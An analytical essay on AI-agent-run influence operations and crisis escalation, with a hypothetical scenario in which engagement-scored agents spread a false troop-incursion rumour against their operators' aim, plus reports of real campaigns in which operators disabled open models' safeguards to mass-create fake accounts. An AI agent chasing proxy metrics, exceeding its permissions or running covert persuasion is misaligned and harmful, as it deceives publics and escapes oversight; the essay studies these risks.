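# Autonomy and unpredictability of AI-enabled influence operations in international crises

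## How an influence campaign could make a crisis worse

An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to change what a foreign or domestic audience believes or does. Governments, political parties, armed groups and firms for hire all run them. These operations used to need many people to write posts, maintain false identities and watch how readers reacted. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now do much of this work. An operator can also connect a model to software tools so that it carries out a task in many steps without a prompt for each. A model set up this way is usually called an AI agent.

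During a confrontation between two states, one state's AI-enabled influence campaign might do something its operators neither ordered nor foresaw, and the other state might respond as if they had ordered it. No known study follows that whole sequence. The evidence on its separate parts comes from several fields that use the same words differently, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Operations and crises

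A 2019 Carnegie Endowment review found that industry, governments and the media have no common terminology for influence operations. RAND, an American research institute, wrote its own definition for *Foundations of Effective Influence Operations* (2009) because the US Army and the joint forces had not agreed on one. Its definition covers diplomatic, military and economic measures as well as messages, but only where they target foreigners and further US interests, which is too narrow for most purposes. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) also includes domestic campaigns, because its cases, Mali and Ethiopia, involve governments that target their own citizens. Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for one common technique, in which networks of accounts use false identities together to mislead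 people.

A psychological operation is a military influence operation aimed at the emotions, reasoning or behaviour of a chosen audience. The American armed forces called these "military information support operations" from 2010 until the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored the older name. The memorandum lists foreign governments among the audiences, along with groups and individuals, so officials may themselves be targets.

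An international crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a threat to basic interests, little time to respond and a raised chance of war. This definition follows Brecher and Wilkenfeld's (2007) *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a dataset of 445 crises. Their test of whether a state is in a foreign policy crisis depends on what its highest-level decision-makers perceive, so the threat need not be real. A false rumour could therefore deepen a crisis, or in principle start one, but it would have to alarm those decision-makers, because public fear alone does not meet the definition.

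### Four kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, which RAND published in 2008 for the US Air Force, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may not share them. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target simply because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Words can also cross thresholds, and they are harder to rank than weapons. *Dangerous Thresholds* leaves open whether an attempt to kill a nation's leader is more provocative than a grave insult to its religion.

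Escalation can come about in several ways, and invented examples from influence campaigns show how they differ.

- **Deliberate.** A state crosses the threshold knowing, at least roughly, that it is doing so. A government circulates a forged video of a massacre because it wants the fury that will follow.
- **Inadvertent.** A state means the act but does not expect the other side to see it as crossing a threshold. A campaign mocks a rival's senior cleric; its authors think of this as routine needling, and the rival treats it as an attack on the state.
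- **Accidental.** Something happens that nobody in authority intended. A scheduling fault releases, in peacetime, messages that a ministry wrote for the first day of a war.
- **Unauthorised.** A subordinate person or system acts beyond its orders. A contractor whose job is to sway civilians starts urging the rival's conscripts to desert.

*Dangerous Thresholds* uses only the first three categories and counts disobedience by subordinates as accidental. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, similarly groups unauthorised launches with mechanical failure and false alarms. A separate name for unauthorised actions is useful once software acts on people's behalf. An engineer can repair a broken scheduler, but an agent that works as built and still exceeds its orders raises a question about what its builders allowed it to do.

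The remedies differ as well. A state can deter a rival from deliberate escalation by threatening punishment or by making the move pointless. Deterrence does not prevent inadvertent escalation, because the rival does not realize that its action is escalatory, so RAND argues for making thresholds clear beforehand. For accidents, RAND recommends training, clear rules and tight command. Threatening a government over something its software did by mistake would not address the cause, although it might persuade that government to supervise the software better.

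### How much the software decides

"AI-enabled" covers everything from a translator's aid to a campaign that largely runs itself. Four degrees of automation are worth keeping apart.

| Degree | What the software does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts content | Writes, translates or rewords messages on request | Which messages go out, when, from which accounts and to whom |
| Fixed pipeline | Produces and posts messages by preset rules | The topics, schedule, accounts and audience |
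| Agents choose | Picks at least some of the content, timing or targets | The aim, the limits and the measure of success |
| Agents plan together | Divides work among several agents, which share information and change tactics | The aim and the limits, and possibly little else |

A campaign counts as agent-run if agents make at least some of the choices about content, timing or targets, and investigators have reported such campaigns. Campaigns that need little human oversight are more speculative. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder and colleagues describe a "swarm" as agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied voices, adapt to reactions in real time, need minimal human oversight and can work across platforms. They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they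 expect mixed teams of people and machines to come first.

Their own ladder of automation also has four levels, but they divide them differently. Fixed pipelines have no level of their own, and the top level is for swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. They treat such swarms as speculative. They do not count a thousand synthetic accounts reposting central messages on a timetable as a swarm, because the accounts may be automated and coordinated but do not adapt. They also exclude many accounts run by one person with a chatbot's help, because the person is still in control.

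### Autonomy, unpredictability and a logic of its own

Autonomy is how much a system decides without a person. A system is unpredictable when its operators or observers cannot say beforehand what it will do, even if it stays within its instructions. The two often increase together, but not always. A fixed pipeline has almost no autonomy, yet a language model inside it may word a message in a way that nobody expected and that causes offence. An agent that can choose when to post has more autonomy, but it may predictably post at eight every evening because that is when people read.

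People sometimes say that an AI campaign could develop an operational logic of its own. This can mean a pattern of choices that its operators did not specify and that follows from the system's objective, feedback or interactions. At least three forms of this can be tested.

Operators can rarely measure whether a foreign public has changed its mind, so they use proxies such as replies and shares. An AI agent that adjusts its messages to raise those numbers may do so at the expense of the campaign's aim. Influence campaigns relied on this kind of feedback before AI agents existed. *Foundations of Effective Influence Operations* found that even the best theories of persuasion explain relatively little, and it advised planners to test messages, measure the results and adapt. But a human planner reading the figures also knows what the campaign is for. Researchers can test for this problem by keeping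 an agent's instructions the same, changing its measure of success, and checking whether its content shifts to fit the new measure and away from the stated aim.

Agents may also coordinate in ways nobody programmed. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* raises the possibility of loosely governed "societies" of agents that form norms and divide labour among themselves, so an investigator looking for a chain of command might find none. This is a conjecture about where the technology could go, but an experimenter can test it by running the same agents singly and together, then looking for roles, timing or shared claims that appear only in the group and that nobody wrote into the agents' code or instructions.

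An agent may also act outside its assigned task, for example by contacting an audience it was not told to contact or using an account it was not permitted to use. To detect this, someone must write down the agent's permissions before the run and compare them with the log afterwards. This test works poorly when orders are vague, because an agent told to "reduce support for the war" without stated limits can hardly exceed its instructions.

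None of this requires an AI system to be conscious or to want power. A system that selects messages like those that scored well before can produce the first pattern without any model of the country it is targeting.

### People and software on both sides

Debates about oversight usually focus on the sender. A human is in the loop when a person approves each action, and on the loop when a person watches and can intervene. Approving every message is hard to sustain at high volume. If each message takes ten seconds to review, a campaign of 5,000 posts a day would occupy one reviewer for nearly fourteen hours. A reviewer who approves messages one at a time can also miss their combined effect, as when several hundred posts, each containing an innocent-looking question about whether a bridge is safe, together create a rumour that it isn't.

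Automated decision support is software that collects, summarises or assesses information, or recommends options, for human decision-makers. Senders use it to see whether a campaign is working. As early as 2009, RAND judged automated content analysis mature enough to track foreign leaders' statements and to check whether a campaign's messages were getting into the media.

The receiving state may use similar tools to monitor social media. Its software groups posts, estimates their reach and summarizes them for a duty officer, who decides what to report to superiors. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policymakers who use social media to gauge national opinion may mistake a synthetic consensus for a real one. The officer may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. People can therefore be involved on both sides without knowing how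 much the other side has automated.

### From a post to a mobilisation order

For an agent's unplanned behaviour to make a crisis worse, five things have to happen:

1. The system departs from its operator's intent.
2. Its output reaches the rival's public or officials.
3. They read it as state policy.
4. Their checks fail to correct that reading.
5. The rival state escalates.

In a hypothetical crisis, neighbouring northern and southern states both claim a river valley. A clash between patrols has killed two southern soldiers, and each army has moved brigades towards the river. The northern government does not want the south to mobilise, so it pays a firm to spread war-weariness among southern social media users. The firm has several AI agents pose as 400 invented southerners. It instructs the agents to make war look pointless and scores them by the number of replies and shares they get.

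Posts about the cost of war get little response. Then one persona asks whether anyone else has heard engines near the old bridge, and gets many replies. The other agents read the same scores, and within hours they are posting about the bridge too, with some personas claiming to have seen northern troops on it. The firm's operator is on the loop and watches an engagement chart rise all evening. Nobody in the north ordered this, and it works directly against what the north wanted.

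A southern radio host reads out the rumour, and families in the nearest town start packing their cars. (Analysts use the six-category Breakout Scale to describe how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts.) At the southern interior ministry, monitoring software reports a surge of eyewitness accounts of an incursion.

By midnight southern analysts have traced some of the accounts to the firm, and the firm to the northern government. They wrongly conclude that the north is sowing confusion to cover a crossing. A paper on The Forge, an Australian military education site, lists three ways in which automated systems drive escalation, one of which is the difficulty of telling a machine's error from a deliberate hostile act. The paper is about weapons, so the comparison with influence campaigns is only an analogy. But covert campaigns look worse in one respect, because a government can't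 explain that a campaign strayed, as it could with a drone, without first admitting that it was running one.

The south still has ways to find out the truth, and in many crises they would probably be enough. An officer can ring the bridge post, send up a drone or call the northern foreign ministry. On this night, however, the valley's phone network is overloaded and cloud covers the river. The northern diplomat who answers has not been told about the campaign and sincerely denies that it exists. The southern analysts know the denial is false, so they discount everything else he says. The Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* lists misperception, poor communication and unauthorised operations among the reasons the fog of war raises the risk of inadvertent escalation, and the southern officials face some of each.

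Before dawn, the southern cabinet calls up reserves and orders artillery forward to the river, a move the north has long said it would treat as preparation for war. The order is deliberate but based on a false report, a mixed case that *Dangerous Thresholds* likens in some ways to accidental escalation. The crisis is not yet a war and may never become one. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* says that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation, but grants that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis. The fifth step therefore covers only whether the state crosses a threshold, which is a much lower bar than war.

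The story needed a good deal of bad luck because all five steps had to happen. The chance of that is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. If each chance were 50 per cent, about 3 per cent of campaigns would complete all five steps. Nobody knows the real figures, and they surely differ between crises. A laboratory result showing that agents often drift from their instructions would raise the estimate for the first step but not for the other four.

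A bored employee of the same firm could also have started the bridge rumour by inventing the engines, and events that night could have unfolded the same way. An argument that AI agents in particular are dangerous would have to show that they depart from their orders more often than hired people do, spread the result faster, or leave the sender less able to notice and call it off.

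## What escalation theory predicts

Scholars have several explanations of how states end up in conflicts that neither side wanted, and each can be stretched to cover an influence campaign that departs from its instructions. Other scholars, most of whom study cyber conflict, think that digital provocations rarely escalate. Nearly all of this work concerns weapons, hacking or leaders' public threats, so it applies to influence campaigns only by analogy, and some of the analogies are stronger than others.

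### Escalation that neither side wants

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a conventional war in Europe could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wished to make. Radars and command centres often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker may bomb them to protect its aircraft, but the defender may see this as the start of an attempt to disarm it and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. In his later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen presents this pressure as a natural part of conventional war that can arise without an accident or a deliberate preference for nuclear weapons.

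Posen attributes escalation to the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to defend itself make its rivals less safe. The fog of war is confusion that keeps the people in charge from seeing what is happening. Offensive doctrine makes both worse because forces that plan to strike early threaten what a rival most needs to protect.

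Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, applies the same framework to AI. Most of the article is about conventional weapons that AI could make better at finding and destroying nuclear forces. A smaller part deals with digital information, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, each government judges the other's intentions from incomplete information and fears a surprise attack.
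2. AI tools let more actors put false or inflammatory material into that information, and they increase the amount that officials have to sort.
3. Officials who are overloaded and short of time rely more on mental shortcuts. They tend to read hostile talk as unprovoked malice, when it may be a response to something their own side did.
4. AI-enabled information campaigns therefore raise the risk of escalation that neither government wants.

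Johnson's examples include a third party that spreads false reports of a nuclear detonation, or of missiles leaving their garrison, to set two nuclear rivals against each other. A state might also try to turn a rival's public towards peace, but he thinks this could "dangerously backfire", as it did for the northern government in the river-valley example. Like Schroeder and colleagues, Johnson worries about leaders who gauge public feeling from social media.

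The analogy with Posen is loose in one respect, because bombing a radar weakens the defender and gives its fear a physical basis, while a rumour about a bridge destroys nothing and an officer can check the bridge. The closest parallel is a campaign that reaches the people who operate nuclear forces, which Johnson also considers, because it might make a government doubt whether its weapons would work when needed. An agent that widened its audience from civilians to missile crews to get more replies would bring a minor campaign much closer to Posen's case.

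Johnson calls the effect of these techniques in a nuclear crisis "empirically untested". He also expects some uses of AI to reduce the danger, for instance by helping early-warning systems avoid false alarms. His main recent example is the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019, which he describes inconsistently. In the journal article, he writes that false posts promoted calls for retaliation. In his shorter version for the Modern War Institute, he makes the much larger claim that the rhetoric they inflamed led to the retaliation itself.

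### The cyber record

Digital provocations seem less dangerous than this suggests, since years of hacking between hostile states have not produced escalation. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, concluded that cyber operations are poor tools for escalating. A state that wants to hit back may have no suitable cyber weapon ready, and if it has one, it cannot be sure what the weapon will do. *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* (2022), a book chapter, draws on decades of research to conclude that digital conflict typically does not lead to escalation and has not caused the death and destruction that early writers forecast. The chapter describes most cyber operations as a digital form of political warfare, deniable and below the level of armed conflict, which makes this record relevant to influence campaigns as well.

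Part of the explanation may be that leaders treat different kinds of force as separate. Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, pictured escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs with gaps, or firebreaks, that leaders hesitate to cross. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider's *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) applies the idea to digital attacks. Kreps and Schneider want to move beyond "effects-based" reasoning, in which a state's response depends only on how much damage it has suffered. If the means matter too, a government that would shell a rival for killing ten people with a missile might not do so over a digital operation that killed ten. To escalate a crisis into armed conflict, an influence operation would have to push it across at least one firebreak.

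But most of the record comes from times when war was not close. Buchanan and Cunningham study a possible crisis between the United States and China, which they treat as a most likely case for escalation specific to cyber capabilities. Outside a crisis, political and strategic considerations can suppress any incentive the technology creates to use force. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the effect depends on circumstances. In calmer times, cyber operations can release pressure, because states feel less threatened by temporary, covert acts that kill nobody. When crises are frequent, states are less willing to accept the same acts as a release of pressure. In an acute crisis, cyber capabilities tempt both sides to act early, since they work best as a surprise and war may seem likely anyway.

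AI also removes one of the restraints that Borghard and Lonergan describe. An intrusion into a guarded network can take a long time to prepare, so a government may not have one ready when it wants to retaliate. With a language model and a stock of invented personas, it can launch an influence campaign within hours. Their other restraint still applies, because nobody can be sure how an influence campaign will affect its audience.

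The cyber record is therefore good evidence that a strange or offensive campaign outside a crisis will probably not cause escalation. It is much weaker evidence about campaigns during an acute crisis, such as the night after a border clash, because such crises are rare and the record includes few of them.

### Speed

In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted in unexpected ways and American share prices plunged. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at roughly $1 trillion. Markets then adopted circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly. Paul Scharre, who works on military technology at the Center for a New American Security, argued in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that battlefields have no circuit breakers, so automated forces that react to each other could produce a "flash war".

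The argument depends on three premises: automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can consult, each response provokes another, and nobody can stop both sides' systems. If all three hold, fighting could intensify before anyone with authority understands what is going on. Scharre has since put the idea more tentatively, raising it as a question in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

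AI agents running two rival influence campaigns could escalate a dispute overnight by answering each other's claims with harsher ones, leaving each side with thousands of posts that no official has read. Unlike a trading algorithm's sale, which moves the price by itself, a post leads to military action only if somebody orders it. A cabinet that distrusts its information can often wait a few hours for better information, and waiting is less risky when the threat is a rumour than when missiles may already be in the air.

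The flash-war argument applies to influence campaigns only in a weaker form. The campaign changes quickly while governments consult at their usual pace, so by the time one foreign ministry has reached the other, the claims they need to discuss have changed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) gives a reason to take even this weaker form seriously. No proxy conflict during the Cold War grew into a war between the great powers, and the paper attributes this to management of a continuously high risk, which sometimes barely succeeded and was possible partly because leaders had hours to decide.

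The lack of a circuit breaker is a less serious problem for influence campaigns than for weapons. Nobody can impose one on two rival states, but a government can put one on its own campaign, for example by having the software stop posting whenever replies rise above a set rate. The government loses little by pausing a campaign, whereas a commander who pauses air defences during an attack may lose the base.

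### Anger at home

Public pressure may stop a leader from compromising in a crisis. Fearon (1994) models this problem formally in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. At every moment in the crisis, each of two leaders chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs "audience costs", which grow the longer the public confrontation lasts. The leader with the stronger domestic audience, typically the leader of a democracy, is less likely to back down.

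In the model, these costs help leaders learn whether an adversary really prefers war to a settlement. A leader who makes a public threat, knowing that backing down would incur these costs, has shown some resolve. The danger comes when both leaders commit themselves before it is clear which of them cares more.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each leader would lose 10 units of political support by giving up the river valley and 15 by going to war, so both would rather concede than fight. Then a campaign floods both countries with stories of atrocities, and public fury raises the loss from conceding to 16. Both leaders now prefer war, even though neither the valley nor the armies have changed.

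A foreign campaign may be worse in this respect than a leader's own threat. In Fearon's account, a leader chooses to raise the audience costs of backing down, and the rival learns from that choice. When a foreign campaign raises those costs, the leader has signalled nothing, so the rival may still expect the concession the leader would have made before the campaign.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely make threats that commit them to act. They warn of "grave consequences" and keep the option of backing down. Voters care more about a policy's results than about whether it matches what the leader said, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.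 Voters also care about national honour whether or not the leader has threatened anyone. Authoritarian governments threatened by democracies do not seem to reason about audience costs as the theory expects.

These findings weaken Fearon's theory more than they weaken the argument about influence campaigns. Snyder and Borghard define audience costs narrowly, as the penalty leaders face for making a threat and then not carrying it out. They accept that a hawkish public may punish leaders for weak policies, and the few cases in which they did find audience costs involved publics that already wanted a hard line. A campaign that makes people angrier at the rival works through hawkish opinion, whether or not a leader has backed down from a threat. The argument does require evidence that a campaign can make a public markedly more hawkish within days, which neither side of the audience-costs debate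 provides.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) models two countries that are at peace, in crisis or at war. In each period, both choose a peaceful, crisis-level or war-level action, and the more hostile choice sets the state for the next period. A country incurs its audience cost when it chooses an action below the current level of hostility while its opponent stays at that level or goes higher. The paper fits the model to monthly records of disputes from 1993 to 2007, estimates an audience cost for each country, and then calculates what would happen if those costs were higher.

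| Effect of raising audience costs | Share of country pairs |
|---|---|
| The country starts disputes more often | 81% |
| The country stands firm more often | 78% |
| Its opponent concedes more often | 75% |
| The pair has fewer disputes in the long run | two-thirds |
| The pair is at peace more often, if both countries' costs rise | 80% |

The first four rows include each pair twice, once from each country's side. Higher costs made countries less willing to back down, but the world was more peaceful because governments avoided starting disputes with opponents who would not yield.

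In the model, angry publics seem to be good for peace because each country has a fixed cost of backing down, which its opponents can take into account before a dispute starts. An influence campaign in the middle of a crisis would raise this cost suddenly, when it is too late to deter anyone from starting the dispute. The campaign might well still make the country more stubborn, but it probably would not have the deterrent effect.

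Erica Lonergan, who previously published as Erica Borghard, co-wrote both this critique of audience costs and much of the cyber research. The two bodies of work are therefore less independent than the different names suggest. The argument that the danger is low relies a good deal on one scholar and her co-authors, though that is no reason to reject it.

### Errors at scale

Tyler Fleming, who spent ten years as a non-commissioned officer supporting US Army special forces, raises a similar worry in *AI Enhanced Risks to Irregular Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). Irregular warfare is a struggle for influence over a population, and Fleming regards people's unpredictable responses as its defining feature. Operations that achieve their immediate aim often cause something worse later, as when American support for Afghan fighters against the Soviet Union helped to create the conditions for the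 Taliban. AI adds speed, scale and precision, but leaves people less time to notice a mistake and change course. Fleming concludes that AI will make these operations both more powerful and more unpredictable.

He offers historical examples but no measurements. All the operations he cites went wrong, so they cannot show how often operations go wrong. They also took years or decades to go wrong and did not use AI, so they cannot show that faster operations would have turned out worse.

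The claim about scale is the best supported, because part of it is arithmetic. Suppose a rival government would find one post in a thousand seriously provocative. A team that writes 50 posts a day would produce one such post about every three weeks, while a system that writes 5,000 would produce about five a day. Most of these would go unnoticed, as most posts do, but the operator could no longer hope to avoid provocative posts altogether.

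Mistakes are worse when they share a cause. Agents that use the same model and optimize for the same score may all make the same mistake at the same time, as the agents in the river-valley example did with the bridge. To a monitoring team, hundreds of accounts making one claim look like the result of somebody's decision, whereas unrelated errors look like noise.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, gives reasons to doubt that speed, scale and autonomy always increase danger. A threat may be more credible if the other side knows an autonomous system will carry it out. Fast systems may also strengthen deterrence, because quick punishment is hard to block. Better information about a rival's forces and intentions should mostly help if the algorithms are reliable. She concludes that AI is "not likely to have a uniform effect" on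 deterrence, which leaves open how large the effects could be. She also leaves open what triggers AI-enabled escalation and what patterns it follows.

Lonergan also describes a drawback that applies closely to influence campaigns. Deterrence requires reassurance as well as threats, because a rival has to believe it will escape punishment if it complies. Delegating decisions to AI agents undermines that belief if nobody can easily reverse the decisions, or if the rival suspects that nobody can. Suppose the north promises to call off its campaign in return for a southern pullback. The promise is worth little if the firm's agents have opened accounts the firm does not know about, and almost as little if the south only thinks they have.

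### Deniability

Secrecy can help governments avoid a fight. Lonergan and Lonergan (2023), in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, argue that cyber operations can sometimes make it easier to calm a crisis. The damage is often temporary and the culprit uncertain, so both governments have room to settle the matter quietly. A government that has not publicly named the attacker faces no public demand to retaliate. In the valley, southern intelligence could trace the personas to the north and tell only the prime minister, who could then message the north privately. The personas would go silent without either government backing down in public.

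This depends on keeping the affair between governments, which is easier with hacking than with influence campaigns. An intrusion into a ministry's network may stay secret for months, but an influence campaign has to reach the public to work, so people see its claims before the government has decided what to do. The sponsor may still be secret, which leaves the government some freedom in how it responds. But even if it keeps quiet about who is spreading the bridge rumour, it must still deal with a town that believes it.

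The sender must also be able to stop. Kempkey and colleagues point out that governments have long fought through proxies partly because the loose connection let them disown an act and restrain the proxy afterwards. They expect autonomous systems and shorter decision times to make both harder. But they also list proxy deniability among the factors that could limit the danger, so they leave the question open.

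Uncertainty about who ran a campaign can also lead a government to blame the wrong actor. Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, published by the Modern War Institute, is about wars that a third party sets off between two others. It opens with a false 2016 news story that led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel publicly that Pakistan, too, had nuclear weapons. The uncertainty that lets a guilty government save face also leaves an innocent one unable to prove it wasn't involved. Deniability probably helps when both governments want to de-escalate and the sender controls its software. Otherwise, it may do more harm than good.

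### What a campaign reveals about an attack

Many of these arguments depend on what a government should infer when it discovers a hostile campaign. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes that inference precise. The figures that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that in a certain kind of crisis there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is planning an attack. If it is, the chance of seeing a hostile influence campaign is 0.8, because attackers like to confuse their victims first. If it isn't, the chance is 0.2. The probability of an attack, once the government has seen a campaign, is

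(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17 per cent.

Now suppose that states begin to use autonomous systems. Campaigns are cheap enough to run all the time, and some turn hostile without orders. The chance of seeing a hostile campaign when no attack is coming rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.61, or about 7 per cent. In a thousand such crises, the numbers would be:

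| | Campaigns before a planned attack | Campaigns with no attack planned | Chance of attack, given a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| After automation | 40 | 570 | 7% |

A government that has not noticed the change still assumes that each campaign signals a 17 per cent chance of attack. If it mobilises whenever the chance reaches 15 per cent, it will mobilise needlessly in 570 crises out of a thousand, up from 190. The rival can see the mobilisation and may respond.

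A government that has noticed the change avoids this mistake and is calmer, but it learns less from a real warning and is easier to surprise. A campaign used to raise its estimate of the chance of an attack from 5 per cent to 17, and now raises it only to 7. The absence of a campaign used to lower the estimate to 1.3 per cent, and now lowers it only to 2.6.

Even the mistaken government thinks an attack unlikely on the evidence of the campaign alone, which fits the finding that digital provocations rarely escalate by themselves. The error matters more in combination. Suppose that satellites also show troop movements of a kind that is ten times as likely before an attack as otherwise. The government with outdated figures now puts the chance of attack at 68 per cent, while the correct figure is 41. One cabinet believes that war is probably coming, and the other, with the same reports on the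 table, believes that it probably isn't. (The calculation assumes that the troops are not moving because of the campaign. If they are, both figures are too high.)

Autonomy therefore creates two opposite risks. Governments that have not adjusted to it may be needlessly alarmed, while those that have may miss real warnings. Which risk is larger depends on how fast governments adjust and how harmful a false alarm is compared with a surprise attack. A government could reduce both risks by learning to tell which campaigns have strayed from their operators' orders, because it could then discount those and still treat the others as warnings. But a rival planning an attack would have a strong reason to make its campaign look like a malfunction.

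### Directions without sizes

Theorists can say whether a factor makes escalation more or less likely, but rarely by how much. The older literature on military automation has the same weakness. The Forge's paper on automated weapons reports that studies disagree about whether they are escalatory, and that one report concluding they probably are was largely conceptual and offered no empirical cases.

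Kempkey and colleagues come closer than most to calculating the risk of escalation. They express the chance that a smaller conflict grows into a great-power war as a product of four terms: how often such conflicts occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that leads to escalation, and how often efforts to calm things down fail. They then judge whether AI is likely to raise or lower the terms, but warn that they are judging only the direction of AI's effect, not its size.

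AI could make escalation both more likely to begin and easier to contain, so knowing the direction of each effect is not enough to predict the outcome. For example, if escalation begins in 10 per cent of crises and diplomats contain it 80 per cent of the time, 2 per cent of crises get out of hand. If autonomous campaigns raised the first figure to 15 per cent and better monitoring raised the second to 90 per cent, only 1.5 per cent of crises would get out of hand. If monitoring did not improve, 3 per cent would. Deciding whether the optimists or the pessimists are right requires measuring how often agents depart from their instructions, how often anyone notices, and how often a government acts on what it sees.

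## Records of campaigns run with AI agents

Journalists, technology companies and unnamed US officials have described real campaigns that used AI agents. Few public accounts include both the operators' instructions and a record of what the software did, so readers can rarely tell whether an agent followed its instructions. Most accounts give some idea of which decisions people made themselves, but there are conflicting accounts of the campaigns that would matter most in a crisis.

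### The campaigns that officials call autonomous

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run influence campaigns with very little human involvement. Its sources were security researchers and US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly. According to the version in The Indian Express, the operators started from Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In most cases they had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The sources concluded that states backed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns and that private companies ran two Israeli ones.

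The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of the same investigation, adds the officials' claim that agents built on Chinese models handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. Agents can handle a stage without deciding what happens in it. For example, an agent can open an account and post to it all day on topics and at times that a person has chosen.

IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the Israeli spyware company NSO, ran one of the Israeli campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told Ynet (in Hebrew) that the firm had bought about 10,000 social media accounts and that agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had operated about 1,000 of them. He said the model chose the topics and texts without direct human involvement. The accounts commented on posts about Israel's coming election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and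 some opposing him, and tried to draw other users into conversation. Sellek said the comments had not been very successful.

By this description, people acquired the accounts and software chose the content, which is enough to make the campaign agent-run. It is less clear how much the agents' instructions narrowed that choice. A model told to get replies from Israelis in an election year would probably post about Netanyahu without being told to, and might well argue both sides.

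Sellek also said that IntelEye does not run influence campaigns and that this was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, but he conceded that the firm should have told the platforms. A Meta spokesperson called the activity an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms, and said that automated systems had removed most of them. Comments on both sides of the election are consistent with an experiment, but also with a product demonstration for possible clients. Sellek's claim about the model's role is also convenient for the company, because it puts some distance between its staff and the posts. Settling either point would require the agents' instructions and logs.

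If he is right, a model chose political messages for about a thousand accounts during a real election campaign, and the accounts' readers could not have known it was a test. Even so, the model would not have departed from its instructions, because the firm had left the choice to it.

The Chinese campaign is harder to describe because the reporting on it rests mainly on the sources' judgement that the state was behind it. Other evidence of Chinese work includes leaked documents, covered in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, was building AI influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to support covert campaigns. One group used it to draft comments and images blaming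 new data centres for higher electricity bills.

### Two descriptions of an Iranian network

The officials found the Iranian campaign especially worrying. A month earlier, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had described an Iranian network that looks very much like it.

| | Officials' account in the Times | Meta's account |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 |
| Period | First half of 2026 | Report mainly covers the first half of 2026 |
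| False identities | Everyday Americans in major cities | Activists, students and designers in cities such as Washington and San Diego |
| Approach | Tagged journalists and politicians | Tagged journalists and politicians |
| Content | Memes, anti-Republican views | Memes, anti-Republican views, immigration, Israel and the Palestinians |
| Who ran it | AI agents | People, who made some of the content with AI |

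These are probably the same network, or two views of one network that spanned several platforms. No public statement confirms this, and if they are the same, the entries in the last row contradict each other.

Meta refers to "network operators" in nearly all its cases, including one in which software wrote comments automatically, so the phrase does not establish that a person chose each post. Meta also has limited evidence of human control because it sees the accounts and their connections but not the software on the operators' own computers.

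The officials' version has a similar weakness. They described hundreds of agents opening accounts for all the campaigns taken together, and Iran may have used agents for that stage and people for the rest. Meta removed only 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, few enough for a small team to run by hand. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* described the tactics as not especially novel, which is hard to reconcile with the "first-of-their-kind" campaigns described in the Times.

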